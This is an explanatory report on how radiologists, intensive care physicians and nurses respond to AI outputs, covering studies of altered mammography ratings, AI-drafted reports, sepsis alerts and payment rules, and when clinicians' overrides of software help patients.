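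In a second 2026 experiment, forming an opinion before seeing the software's rating gave radiologists almost no protection against wrong ratings. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms. The team secretly shifted 30% of the software's ratings by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. When radiologists saw an altered rating before deciding, they followed it in 36% of cases. When they decided first, they still changed a correct reading to match the altered rating in 34% of cases.

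Both rates fell by about half, to 18% and 17%, when the radiologists saw heat maps showing which parts of the image had influenced the software. But they saw the heat maps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Even with the heat maps, the most experienced readers followed about one altered rating in six.

In both 2026 experiments, the software was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. The results show how strongly a wrong output can influence a reader, but not how often this happens in practice.

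*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, rather than too much, and treated them as independent evidence even though the software and the radiologist were examining the same image. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but contextual information about the patient did. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. A department could therefore have some radiologists who ignore good advice and others who follow bad advice.

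### A ten-second countdown

These studies did not test whether radiologists defer more when they are rushed. The closest experiment comes from pathology, where specialists examine tissue instead of scans. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with software that was accurate on only about half the images. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

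Rosbach and colleagues counted how often a wrong software output led an expert to abandon a correct answer. An answer counted as correct if the estimate fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. Experts abandoned a correct answer in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (7% each). The rate would have been higher if the researchers had counted only the images on which the software was wrong. Time pressure seemed to make these mistakes larger, with the average error rising from 19 percentage points without the countdown to 28 with it.

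The countdown also moved the experts closer to the software's estimates overall. The researchers scored reliance from 0, for ignoring the software, to 1, for adopting its answer. Someone who first estimated 20%, saw the software's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a modest increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

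Relying more on the software under time pressure can be sensible. Under the countdown, the experts' average error was 15.3 points without the software and 12.2 with it. When they had more time, the software reduced their error by less, from 13.6 points to 11.7. A department might therefore benefit most from such software on its busiest days, when a wrong output could also do the most damage.

A countdown only roughly reproduces the pressure of a full worklist because, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, clinical time pressure usually comes from the number of cases. Their 38 switches from right to wrong are also too few to detect a small change in frequency. Research outside radiology is also inconsistent. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes earlier work in which people were more likely to drop their first judgment and accept an AI recommendation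 when they had more time. The emergency physicians opened SHAKED less often as their shifts went on, which also does not fit a simple rule that pressure increases deference.

### Faster drafts and the errors that remain

When software drafts the report, any mistake the radiologist fails to correct goes to the referring doctor. A useful study therefore has to measure the time saved and check the final reports for errors.

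*GenAI Boosts Radiology Reporting Efficiency* describes one of the largest tests in live practice, which covered 23,960 X-rays at Northwestern University in Chicago, half of them with AI drafts. Radiologists took an average of 160 seconds to document an X-ray with a draft and 189 seconds without one. A radiologist who reads 100 X-rays a day would save about 49 minutes. Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that clinical accuracy did not fall.

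The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on speed. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, colleagues reviewed 800 of the X-rays. Suppose they reviewed 400 ordinary reports and 400 that began as AI drafts. If 3% of ordinary reports contained a serious error, they would expect to find 12 such errors in the first group. If they found 20 in the second, the difference could still easily be due to chance, although an increase of two-thirds would matter a great deal to patients.

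A critical error rate of 3% is realistic for chest X-ray reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found critical errors in 3.0% of reports by other radiologists and 4.6% of AI drafts. To match the human rate, an editor would have to correct about a third of the critical errors in the drafts without adding new ones. That seems achievable, but the editor would have to stay alert while reading drafts of which more than 95 in every 100 have no critical errors. The study assessed the drafts before anyone edited them, so it does not show how many errors would remain after editing.

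An earlier pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), tested the editing directly. The researchers planted one to three errors in half of the drafts and gave all the drafts to three radiologists to edit. Average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, with no statistically significant difference in clinically significant errors. Three readers are too few for much reassurance, but planting errors is a good method because the researchers know which errors the radiologists should have caught.

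Radiologists may also edit AI drafts differently as they get used to them. *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* followed five radiologists through 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. Their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds per X-ray, while the share of drafts they considered acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. As with the lung-clot flags, the radiologists may have learned to use the drafts efficiently or become less critical of them. Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues, who ran the study, called for research on how growing confidence in AI affects radiologists' decisions, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*.

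A second reader can catch some of the errors that a radiologist misses when editing an AI draft. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who worked from AI drafts wrote better reports than those who started from scratch, with average quality scores of 4.36 against 4.12. A senior radiologist reviewed every report before its release. A hospital that used the software to replace senior review could not count on the same result.

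*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports the largest time saving but provides the least evidence about safety. Radiologists reported that interpreting a CT scan and preparing the report took 13 minutes with an AI draft and 26 without one. The developers call these results preliminary impressions and say that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

### Reporting time and burnout in daily practice

Even the time savings vary between hospitals that use similar software. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency* (2026) examined 185,044 CT reports by 74 radiologists at two Beijing hospitals. The software detected lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancerous. The study compared the change in reporting time for chest scans with the change for other scans, which the software did not affect.

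At one hospital, reports took an estimated 0.9 minutes longer in the first year with the software, though this could have been due to chance. At the other, radiologists saved time in the first year and more in the second, when chest reports took about 2.7 minutes less than expected from the trend in other scans. Those chest reports had taken about nine minutes before the software arrived. A staffing cut based on the second hospital's saving would have left the first hospital's radiologists short of time.

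Smaller studies are similarly mixed. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one of three radiologists wrote reports 27% faster with AI. The other two showed no significant change, though one of them was somewhat slower on average. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a test of four commercial products. They shortened readings by 6 to 17 seconds for some radiologists, but accuracy did not improve and false positives increased.

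Saving time on one task may also do little to reduce a radiologist's overall workload. Screening mammograms in Norway take only 30 to 60 seconds each, and two radiologists normally read every one. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* calculated that replacing one of the two readers with AI would halve the work of reading these scans but have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they spend much of their time on other tasks.

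This may help explain why fewer radiologists say AI has reduced burnout than expect it to. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes a 2026 survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging. Among those who did not use AI to detect cancer, 56% expected it to reduce burnout, while 29% of users said it had. The survey compared different people at a single time and relied on their impressions, so it does not show that AI fell short of what its users had expected.

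Two surveys in China had conflicting results. In one, which covered 6,726 radiologists, burnout was slightly more common among those who used AI, particularly if they had heavy workloads or disliked the software. In the other, radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. Neither survey can establish cause, because overloaded departments may be quicker to buy AI, and radiologists who are burning out may leave before using it for long.

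## Whether intensive care leaves room to disagree

In intensive care, a clinician who disagrees with a recommendation can still follow part of it. A physician who doubts that a patient needs two litres of fluid can give half a litre, watch the blood pressure and decide again an hour later. Teams make decisions like this all day, so they can correct many of their mistakes. But they have less time for each decision, because a patient in septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure caused by sepsis) can deteriorate within minutes.

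It is also harder than in radiology to know afterwards who was right. A biopsy can show whether a mark on a mammogram was cancer, but no test can show whether a patient who died would have lived with less fluid. Authority is also divided. The nurse watches the patient most closely but needs a physician's order for most treatments, and a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, answers to a senior physician who may be asleep at home.

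Sepsis is the best case for studying these differences. Hospitals have automated the warning and set a standard response, and Medicare's payments now depend partly on how often staff complete that response.

### From a risk score to a treatment bundle

A sepsis model typically recalculates a patient's risk as new vital signs and test results reach the electronic record. When the risk passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, the system alerts a nurse, who examines the patient and calls a physician. The physician can open an order set, a ready-made list of tests and treatments, often with the usual items already selected. Removing an item takes more effort than keeping it, as in the trials of default orders.

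Most American hospitals have the main parts of this pathway. The CDC's *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices*, a 2026 report on 5,430 US hospitals, found that 93% had a standard process for sepsis screening and 87% had sepsis order sets. The figures do not separate AI models from simpler checklists. Many more hospitals monitored how staff treated sepsis, for example how quickly they gave antibiotics (79%), than assessed how staff used their sepsis tools and what effect the tools had (42%).

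The national measure of this care is SEP-1, which CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, introduced in 2015. Within three hours, staff must take blood cultures, give antibiotics and measure lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. Patients with very low blood pressure or very high lactate must also receive a large volume of fluid. Within six hours, according to Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023), staff must repeat the lactate test if the first result was high. For patients in septic shock, they must also start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and record a second assessment of the circulation.

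Scoring is all or nothing, so a hospital gets no credit for a patient who receives antibiotics in 20 minutes but whose lactate test isn't repeated in time. The hospital can also lose credit when a physician leaves out one element for a good reason, although the measure makes some exceptions. Recent versions let a prescriber order less fluid than the standard volume and record a reason, such as kidney failure. A bedside nurse in Adam Hart's position would still need a prescriber to order less fluid.

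SEP-1 also covers only patients whom the hospital has recorded as having sepsis. If a nurse wrongly declines an alert, the late antibiotics count against the hospital, but if staff give antibiotics and fluids to a patient who turns out not to have sepsis, the measure usually excludes the case. A manager who looked only at the score would want staff to act on every alert.

### What the current payment rule rewards

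At first, hospitals only had to report their SEP-1 results, which CMS has published since 2018. Since fiscal year 2026, the results have also affected Medicare payments. CMS withholds 2% of each hospital's base payments for inpatient stays and redistributes the money according to a score, as its *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) explains.

SEP-1 is one of six measures in a safety category that makes up a quarter of this score. Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024) gives the standards for patients discharged between October 2026 and September 2027. To score on achievement, a hospital must have completed the bundle for at least 61.8% of its patients in 2025, and it earns full marks at 86.1%. MHA's *Medicare Quality Programs Reference Guide* (2026) lists the previous year's figures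 as 59.7% and 84.4%. The 2027 guide is two years old, but CMS announced no change to SEP-1 in July 2026. Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026), a notice from May, covers both the reporting and the payment programmes.

The money directly at stake is small. At a hospital with $100 million in base payments, CMS withholds $2 million. If all six safety measures count equally, SEP-1 determines about one twenty-fourth of the score, or roughly $83,000 of that money. The actual figure is probably a few times higher, because CMS pays out everything it withholds and few hospitals come close to a full score, so each point earns more. Even so, Medicare's rule alone seems unlikely to make a manager question a nurse about one patient. A published completion rate, or a department goal based on it, could more easily do so.

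Patient groups welcomed the payment rule. Sepsis Alliance's *Patient Advocates Applaud SEP-1’s Adoption into the CMS VBP Program* (2023) called it a victory for patients and argued that the measure keeps hospital leaders and clinicians alert to sepsis. Supporters also cite research in which mortality was 22% when staff completed the bundle and 27% when they did not. NAHN DC, a nurses' association, repeats these figures in a course listing.

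Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control describes a 2025 study in which patients whose care fell short of the SEP-1 sepsis bundle tended to be older, to have more existing illnesses and to arrive without a fever. After accounting for this complexity, the researchers found no association between completing the bundle and lower mortality, though this does not mean that early antibiotics are useless. The finding suggests that a low SEP-1 score can reflect complicated patients rather than careless staff. These are also the patients for whom a clinician is most likely to have a good reason to depart from the standard treatment.

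From fiscal year 2030, CMS will also reduce payments to hospitals where too many sepsis patients are readmitted within 30 days. Because that measure tracks an outcome rather than whether staff followed a list of steps, it should leave them freer to choose the treatment.

### The Epic model and its successors

Hospitals across the United States adopted the best-known sepsis model, which came from the records supplier Epic. Later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than Epic had claimed, according to Scientific American. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it missed about two-thirds of their hospital's sepsis patients and flagged 18% of all patients, only about 12% of whom had sepsis.

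Epic says that studies in clinical settings found its model improved outcomes, and that a second version performs better. The Michigan results are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of current systems, but they do show that a hospital can build a pathway on a weak model. Nurses at such a hospital who learned to doubt the alerts would have been reasoning correctly.

Evidence from other systems is more encouraging. COMPOSER, developed at UC San Diego Health, examines more than 150 items of patient data. In a study of more than 6,200 sepsis patients, hospital deaths were 17% lower after the hospital began using it, according to Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026). If 11 in every 100 patients had died before, that would mean about two fewer deaths per 100. But the researchers compared periods before and after the hospital adopted the system, without assigning patients at random,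 so other improvements in care may have contributed.

Nahass and colleagues studied an alert that took one decision away from bedside staff by automatically calling the rapid response team, a group of clinicians who go to patients who may be deteriorating. Cheng (2026) summarises the study in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*. The alert was associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more calls to the team, but this association does not show that the alert prevented deaths.

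If the effect is real, it supports a default that interferes fairly little with clinicians' judgment. The software calls somebody with more authority to see the patient, and the people who arrive decide on the treatment. This may even help a nurse who is worried but hesitates to wake a physician. But the extra calls take the team away from other patients, and a nurse who thinks a call is unnecessary cannot easily prevent it.

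The only evidence for some newer models is that they predict well. In September, *An artificial intelligence (AI) tool achieved high diagnostic accuracy* (Cheng, 2026) described a tool that Bhargava and colleagues tested on adults with suspected infection. Its accuracy in these patients may not carry over to everyone on a ward, where sepsis is much rarer.

### Why a good alert is often false

When sepsis is rare, a model can produce more false alerts than true ones, even if it detects most cases and flags only a small share of patients without it. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who do not, and staff need ten minutes to check each alert. The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 patients on ordinary wards and 1,000 in intensive care.

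| | Wards: 5% have sepsis | Intensive care: 20% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 160 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 40 |
| False alerts | 95 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 70% | 33% |
| Time spent checking alerts | 22.5 hours | 40 hours |
| Checking time per correct alert | 34 minutes | 15 minutes |

The model is equally good in both places, yet most of its alerts are false on the wards and most are correct in intensive care. A hospital could raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but the model would then miss more patients.

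Finding each patient with sepsis took a seemingly modest 34 minutes, but the figure is higher if it counts only patients whom staff would otherwise have missed. If nurses on the wards already suspected sepsis in 30 of the 40 patients, the alerts revealed only ten new cases, or one for every 135 minutes of work. Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse at UC Davis, told Scientific American that her hospital's chest sensor had this drawback, since nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much sooner than the device detected them.

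Repeated predictions add to the burden, because a model that recalculates every hour has 24 chances a day to raise a false alert. With a 1% chance each hour, about 21% of patients without sepsis would trigger at least one alert in a day if each hour were independent. Consecutive readings resemble each other, so the real share would be lower, but a small error rate per prediction can still produce many false alerts during a shift.

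Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente, estimated that about half the alerts at his hospital are false, which is quite plausible. Even if he is right, this does not show that the software is bad, since a good model could produce the same proportion. Mitchell also said that his colleagues have trouble trusting the alerts. Kaiser replied that it tests its systems rigorously and monitors them continuously, but the reply reported in Scientific American did not include a false-alert rate. Kaiser has a reasonable argument for making staff evaluate every alert, because nobody can tell which ones are false without looking.

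Many staff seem to ignore AI outputs when they are allowed to. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies of clinicians and AI. In one study, an emergency physician said of a sepsis risk score that "most of us ignore it" because it did not help them decide what to do next. Clinicians generally preferred systems that recommended a specific action, such as a drug dose or a test. They sometimes ordered another test or consulted a colleague because of a prediction they had rejected, which a hospital would miss if it counted only whether they complied.

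### When the software recommends a treatment

Choosing a treatment for sepsis is harder than spotting it. Fluid can restore a patient's circulation, but it can also build up in the lungs, and vasopressors carry their own risks. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a model that recommends treatment every four hours. It finds the 100 past cases most similar to the patient, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. It chooses among 12 combinations of fluids, vasopressors and diuretics, which remove fluid.

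The researchers first applied the model to the records of 6,928 patients. They estimated that its recommendations would have led to better outcomes overall than the doctors' treatments. The advantage disappeared in some of the complex cases where a physician might most want a second opinion, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. For those patients, the estimates slightly favoured the doctors, though the difference could have been due to chance.

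The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians between four and six difficult cases based on real patients. They randomly assigned each physician one of three forms of advice, and withheld the advice for one case. Five sepsis experts, who had not seen the model's output, had already rated 14 to 16 possible treatments for each patient. The table shows how often physicians chose a treatment that the experts had given the top rating.

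| Advice | Physicians' decisions | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by obeying it, which shows that physicians can resist poor advice. For a hospital, the more important comparison is with physicians who had no advice. The improvement over that group was nine percentage points, which could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that the advice helped.

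When physicians saw the single recommendation, they chose exactly that treatment in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% when they could not see it. They chose a neighbouring plan, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of vasopressors, in another 33% of decisions made with the recommendation, and something further from the advice in the remaining 40%. The share choosing a neighbouring plan was the same without advice, but this overall figure combines two opposite changes. When the advice was good, fewer physicians chose a neighbouring plan and more adopted the recommendation itself. When it was poor, the share choosing a neighbouring plan rose from 26% to 39%, although this increase was not statistically significant.

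Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation, and suggest that a surprising recommendation made physicians think again about the patient. One participant described spending more time on a case because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". But part of the benefit may have arisen because, when the model was wrong in these cases, the best treatment was often close to what it had recommended, so moving partway towards its advice tended to help. If the model's errors were larger, moving partway towards its advice could make physicians' plans worse.

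Physicians were also not especially good at recognising poor advice. Seeing a recommendation made them more likely to adopt it exactly, and the researchers found no significant difference in this effect between good and poor recommendations.

Some participants found it frustrating to see conflicting options that the system rated about equally, and those shown treatments to avoid made significantly worse decisions than those shown one recommendation. The researchers had expected the lists of options to leave physicians more room to reason. These results complicate the case for protecting autonomy with less directive software, since physicians may find a clear recommendation easier to challenge.

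The experiment also shows that an agreement rate would be a poor measure of good care here. Without advice, the physicians as a group chose an average of nearly eight different treatments for the same patient. The experts gave their top rating to as many as four treatments and considered at least three likely to help. A physician could therefore disagree with the software and most colleagues and still give good care. The participants, most of whom worked at academic hospitals, made these decisions at a computer, with a median of 106 seconds for each case and no other patients waiting.

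### Unsafe doses in a simulated unit

In an experiment at Imperial College London, thirty-eight intensive care physicians each visited six simulated sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin, a monitor and paper charts. They prescribed hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation and then prescribed again. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with doses far too high or too low. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked.

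The researchers also asked whether the physicians would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses. Including cases in which they asked for a senior or second opinion raises the figure to 92%, which leaves about six of 76 unsafe doses neither stopped nor questioned. The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses. Some of those decisions may have reflected reasonable differences in practice, but they show that vigilance can also block treatment when the software is right.

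Physicians looked at the software's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 960 fixations compared with 700. They did not look significantly more at the software's explanation, or go back to the patient, the monitor and the charts to find out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised a bad dose mostly from what they already knew. Explanations and extra data may therefore help people override a system less than designers hope, at least when the error is obvious.

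These physicians resisted bad advice better than those in Sivaraman and colleagues' study, probably because a wildly wrong dose is easier to spot than a plausible second-best treatment. The researchers also helped them in ways a real unit may not, by telling them that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients and by asking them directly whether to stop each dose. A physician with several patients to see might never notice that an automatic dose needed a decision.

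### Recommendations that come too late

In an emergency, even good advice can arrive after the decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other practitioners from six American health systems. They listened to roughly 90-second accounts of injured children and had 30 more seconds to finish deciding whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no help in some cases, saw a running summary of the child's condition in others, and in the rest saw the summary and then a recommendation. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

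The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no help, and participants took no longer to decide. The summary alone made no significant difference.

It is less clear how much the recommendation itself contributed. In about a third of the decisions for which the software had a recommendation, participants answered and moved on before it appeared. Only 15 changed a wrong answer to the right one after seeing correct advice. Participants were also about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right, which is hard to explain if they were relying on it.

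The researchers describe a trade-off between accuracy and time. Software that waits for the full examination may advise too late, but if it advises earlier it must use incomplete information. They present this as a problem for designers, and did not find that faster recommendations made clinicians less accurate. In about half of the decisions, participants had chosen a first answer before hearing the examination findings, so an early recommendation would have reached more of them before they had chosen an answer. It might also have been harder to override, because they would have had less information of their own to weigh against it.

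### Nurses, residents and senior physicians

In the trauma study, a surgical resident said of a real emergency, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". Others feared their team would trust them less if they chose a different plan. Another resident thought overriding the software would be hard but possible, since doctors already weigh test results against their own judgment.

The London simulation suggests that residents might cope by asking senior colleagues for help. Physicians with less than five years of intensive care experience asked for a senior opinion in 65% of cases, while experienced physicians asked for a second opinion in 25%. The junior physicians stopped slightly fewer unsafe doses themselves, but once the researchers counted these requests, the two groups did about equally well. In practice, a junior doctor's ability to decline a recommendation therefore depends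 heavily on having a senior colleague who will answer, and a unit that has one available during the day may not have one at night.

In the simulation, a researcher playing the bedside nurse also tried up to three times to change each physician's mind about an unsafe recommendation. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision, but two junior physicians who had meant to stop the dose agreed to let it go ahead. In Hart's case the nurse objected, and the experiment did not test whether a nurse could persuade a physician to reject bad advice.

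Nurses have less authority than senior physicians or residents. For *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025) observed 30 shifts in six intensive care units and conducted 12 interviews with unit leaders. Physicians had a great deal of freedom in their decisions, though seniors had to approve what residents proposed. Nurses could adapt care to the patient within their own tasks but depended on physicians for anything beyond them, including permission to give medication. A head of nurse education described bedside nurses who clearly see what the patient needs but have to wait for a physician.

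None of the work that Bienefeld and colleagues observed in the units involved AI, so they predicted its effects from an earlier study in which clinicians and data scientists judged how far software should automate each task. Those participants favoured only partial automation of diagnosis and prescribing, which would leave physicians in control, and much more automation of monitoring. Bienefeld and colleagues expect automated monitoring to free nurses' attention and even let them leave the bedside for a while. Mitchell's account suggests a risk. He said that he can sometimes see that a patient is doing badly when neither the lab results nor the monitor shows it, and a nurse who spends less time at the bedside will have fewer chances to notice.

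Bienefeld and colleagues also think that AI could give nurses more influence. An experienced nurse who senses trouble but hesitates to raise it with a physician could check the hunch against the software's analysis. If the analysis supported the hunch, the nurse would have evidence that a physician would find harder to dismiss. But if it contradicted a correct hunch, the nurse might have to persuade the physician that the software was wrong, or might decide not to raise the concern.

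## Whether overrides help patients, and the case for dividing the work

If clinicians are usually wrong when they disagree with the software, the case for default pathways is stronger and the case for a right to decline is weaker. But how often clinicians are right is not enough to determine whether overrides help patients, because some kinds of override are worth making even if most turn out to be wrong, and others do harm even if most are right.

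### How often an override has to be right

Let p be the probability that an override is right, B the patient's gain if it is right, and L the patient's loss if it is wrong. On average, the override changes the patient's outcome by pB − (1 − p)L, so it helps when p is greater than L/(B + L).

If missing a lung clot is nine times as bad as giving someone blood thinners they do not need, a clinician should be much more certain before rejecting the AI's flag than before adding a diagnosis the AI missed.

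| Override | If it is right | If it is wrong | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the software's flag | The patient avoids needless treatment (gain of 1) | A clot goes untreated (loss of 9) | 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9 |
| Diagnosing a clot that the software did not flag | A clot gets treated (gain of 9) | The patient has needless treatment (loss of 1) | 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1 |

A radiologist who rejects 100 flags and is right about 80 of them spares 80 patients needless treatment but misses 20 clots. If a missed clot counts nine times as much as a needless treatment, the gain is 80 and the loss is 180. A colleague who adds 100 diagnoses and is right about only 20 gains 180 for the clots found and loses 80 for the needless treatments. A hospital that looked only at how often each was right would praise the first radiologist and retrain the second, even though the second did more good. Meehl's test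 for broken-leg exceptions counts how often clinicians are right about them, so it should also weight each kind of error by the harm it does.

The weights are debatable. From radiologists' own recommendations on chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. With those weights, rejecting a flag requires p above two-thirds, and adding a finding requires p above one-third. The formula also leaves out the time an override takes. If the delay harms other patients by an amount c, the threshold rises to (L + c)/(B + L). With c at 0.5 in the clot example, the thresholds become 0.95 and 0.15.

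p depends on the software as well as on the clinician. In the London sepsis simulation, where a third of the recommended doses were unsafe, physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones, so about 59% of their stops were right. If only one dose in a hundred had been unsafe and the physicians had reacted the same way, about 3% of their stops would have been right, though they would probably stop fewer safe doses once they had seen the software perform well. Even at 3%, stopping doses would help on average if an unsafe dose did more than about 35 times as much harm as a needless stop, which is plausible when a needless stop causes only a few minutes' delay.

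### What reviewers found when they checked overrides

Researchers have studied overrides longest in prescribing, where hospitals used simple alerts about allergies, doses and drug interactions well before they used AI. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that outpatient prescribers overrode about half of roughly 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate, but the figure ranged from 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function to 92% for allergy warnings. A hospital that restricted all overrides because of the kidney figure would also have blocked many appropriate overrides of allergy warnings.

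In 2018, Adrian Wong and colleagues published a study of drug-alert overrides in intensive care and what happened to the patients. Reviewers considered about four in five overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed about one in six of the inappropriate overrides and fewer than one in thirty of the appropriate ones. This suggests reviewers can often tell good overrides from bad ones. The comparison is partly circular, though, because someone who thinks an override was a mistake may also be quicker to see a potential injury.

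A reviewer can check most drug alerts against a published rule. To check an AI system's prediction, the reviewer usually has to make the diagnosis again, and there is much less evidence on these overrides. In the lung-clot study, only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, too few to show whether the radiologists had been right. Results are mixed in experiments where the researchers knew the answer or had experts rate the options. Intensive care physicians chose much better treatments than the software recommended, while breast-screening readers overlooked cancers that the software had missed. The researchers also chose difficult cases or planted errors, so their results cannot be used to estimate p for an ordinary shift.

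### Why the right answer often stays hidden

After a radiologist rejects a flag for a clot, the patient usually gets no treatment and no further scan. Suppose radiologists reject 100 flags, and ten of the patients later have another scan, which shows that the radiologists were right about five and wrong about five. The hospital doesn't know whether they were right about the other 90, so they may have been right in anywhere from 5% to 95% of cases. That range includes the 90% threshold, so the hospital cannot tell whether the rejections helped.

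The clinician's decision determines which patients' outcomes anyone sees, which economists call the selective labels problem. Some conditions have no separate test. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an enlarged heart, which doctors can confirm only with imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy.

Clinicians tend to override the software when something about the patient is unusual, so comparing these patients with those whose clinicians followed it does not show whether overrides help. Suppose 10% of patients die after an override and 5% die when the clinician follows the software. If the first group would have had a 15% risk of death under the recommended treatment, the overrides saved lives despite their higher death rate.

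Expert review avoids part of this difficulty, since reviewers can judge every case regardless of what the clinician decided. It works best when the reviewers do not know what the software or the clinician concluded. But their judgment is still informed opinion, which can be wrong. Review also suits stored images better than bedside decisions, because the reviewers cannot examine the patient.

Overrides are also hard to count. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that most evaluations wrongly assume clinicians either accept or reject an output. If a clinician rejects a prediction but it prompts an extra test that finds a different disease, a study would record an override and might credit the clinician alone.

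### Why a good second opinion can make matters worse

Arguments about overrides assume that clinicians see the software's output in every case, which some researchers think is a poor arrangement. If clinicians are bad at combining that output with their own knowledge, showing it to them every time wastes information. A hospital might do better to assign each case to either the software or a clinician, not both.

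The main evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw the image alone, the image with the patient's clinical history, the image with an AI prediction, or all three. The researchers judged the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

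The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of AI and radiologist would have scored 0.88. Yet seeing the AI's predictions slowed radiologists by about 4% without making them more accurate on average. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but less accurate when the AI was unsure.

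A radiologist who gives good advice too little weight should still benefit from it a little. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to double counting. They model the radiologist's final judgment as follows, where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that a finding is present:

final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

An ideal reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI's evidence adds to the radiologist's own reading. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as entirely new, as though it came from a different image.

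This leads to mistakes. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%. The AI reacts to the same shadow, giving an output that is ten times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If the AI has detected nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves to about 35%, just past the one-in-three level at which the typical participant recommended follow-up. The AI's output therefore leads the radiologist to order a needless test, even though the radiologist largely discounted it.

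### Who should read which scan

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to calculate whether the AI or a radiologist should read it. They looked at one finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, and priced a radiologist's reading at $10. They found that the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. If a missed diagnosis costs a very large amount, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The division with the fewest weighted errors also saved $4.90 of the $10 reading cost per patient.

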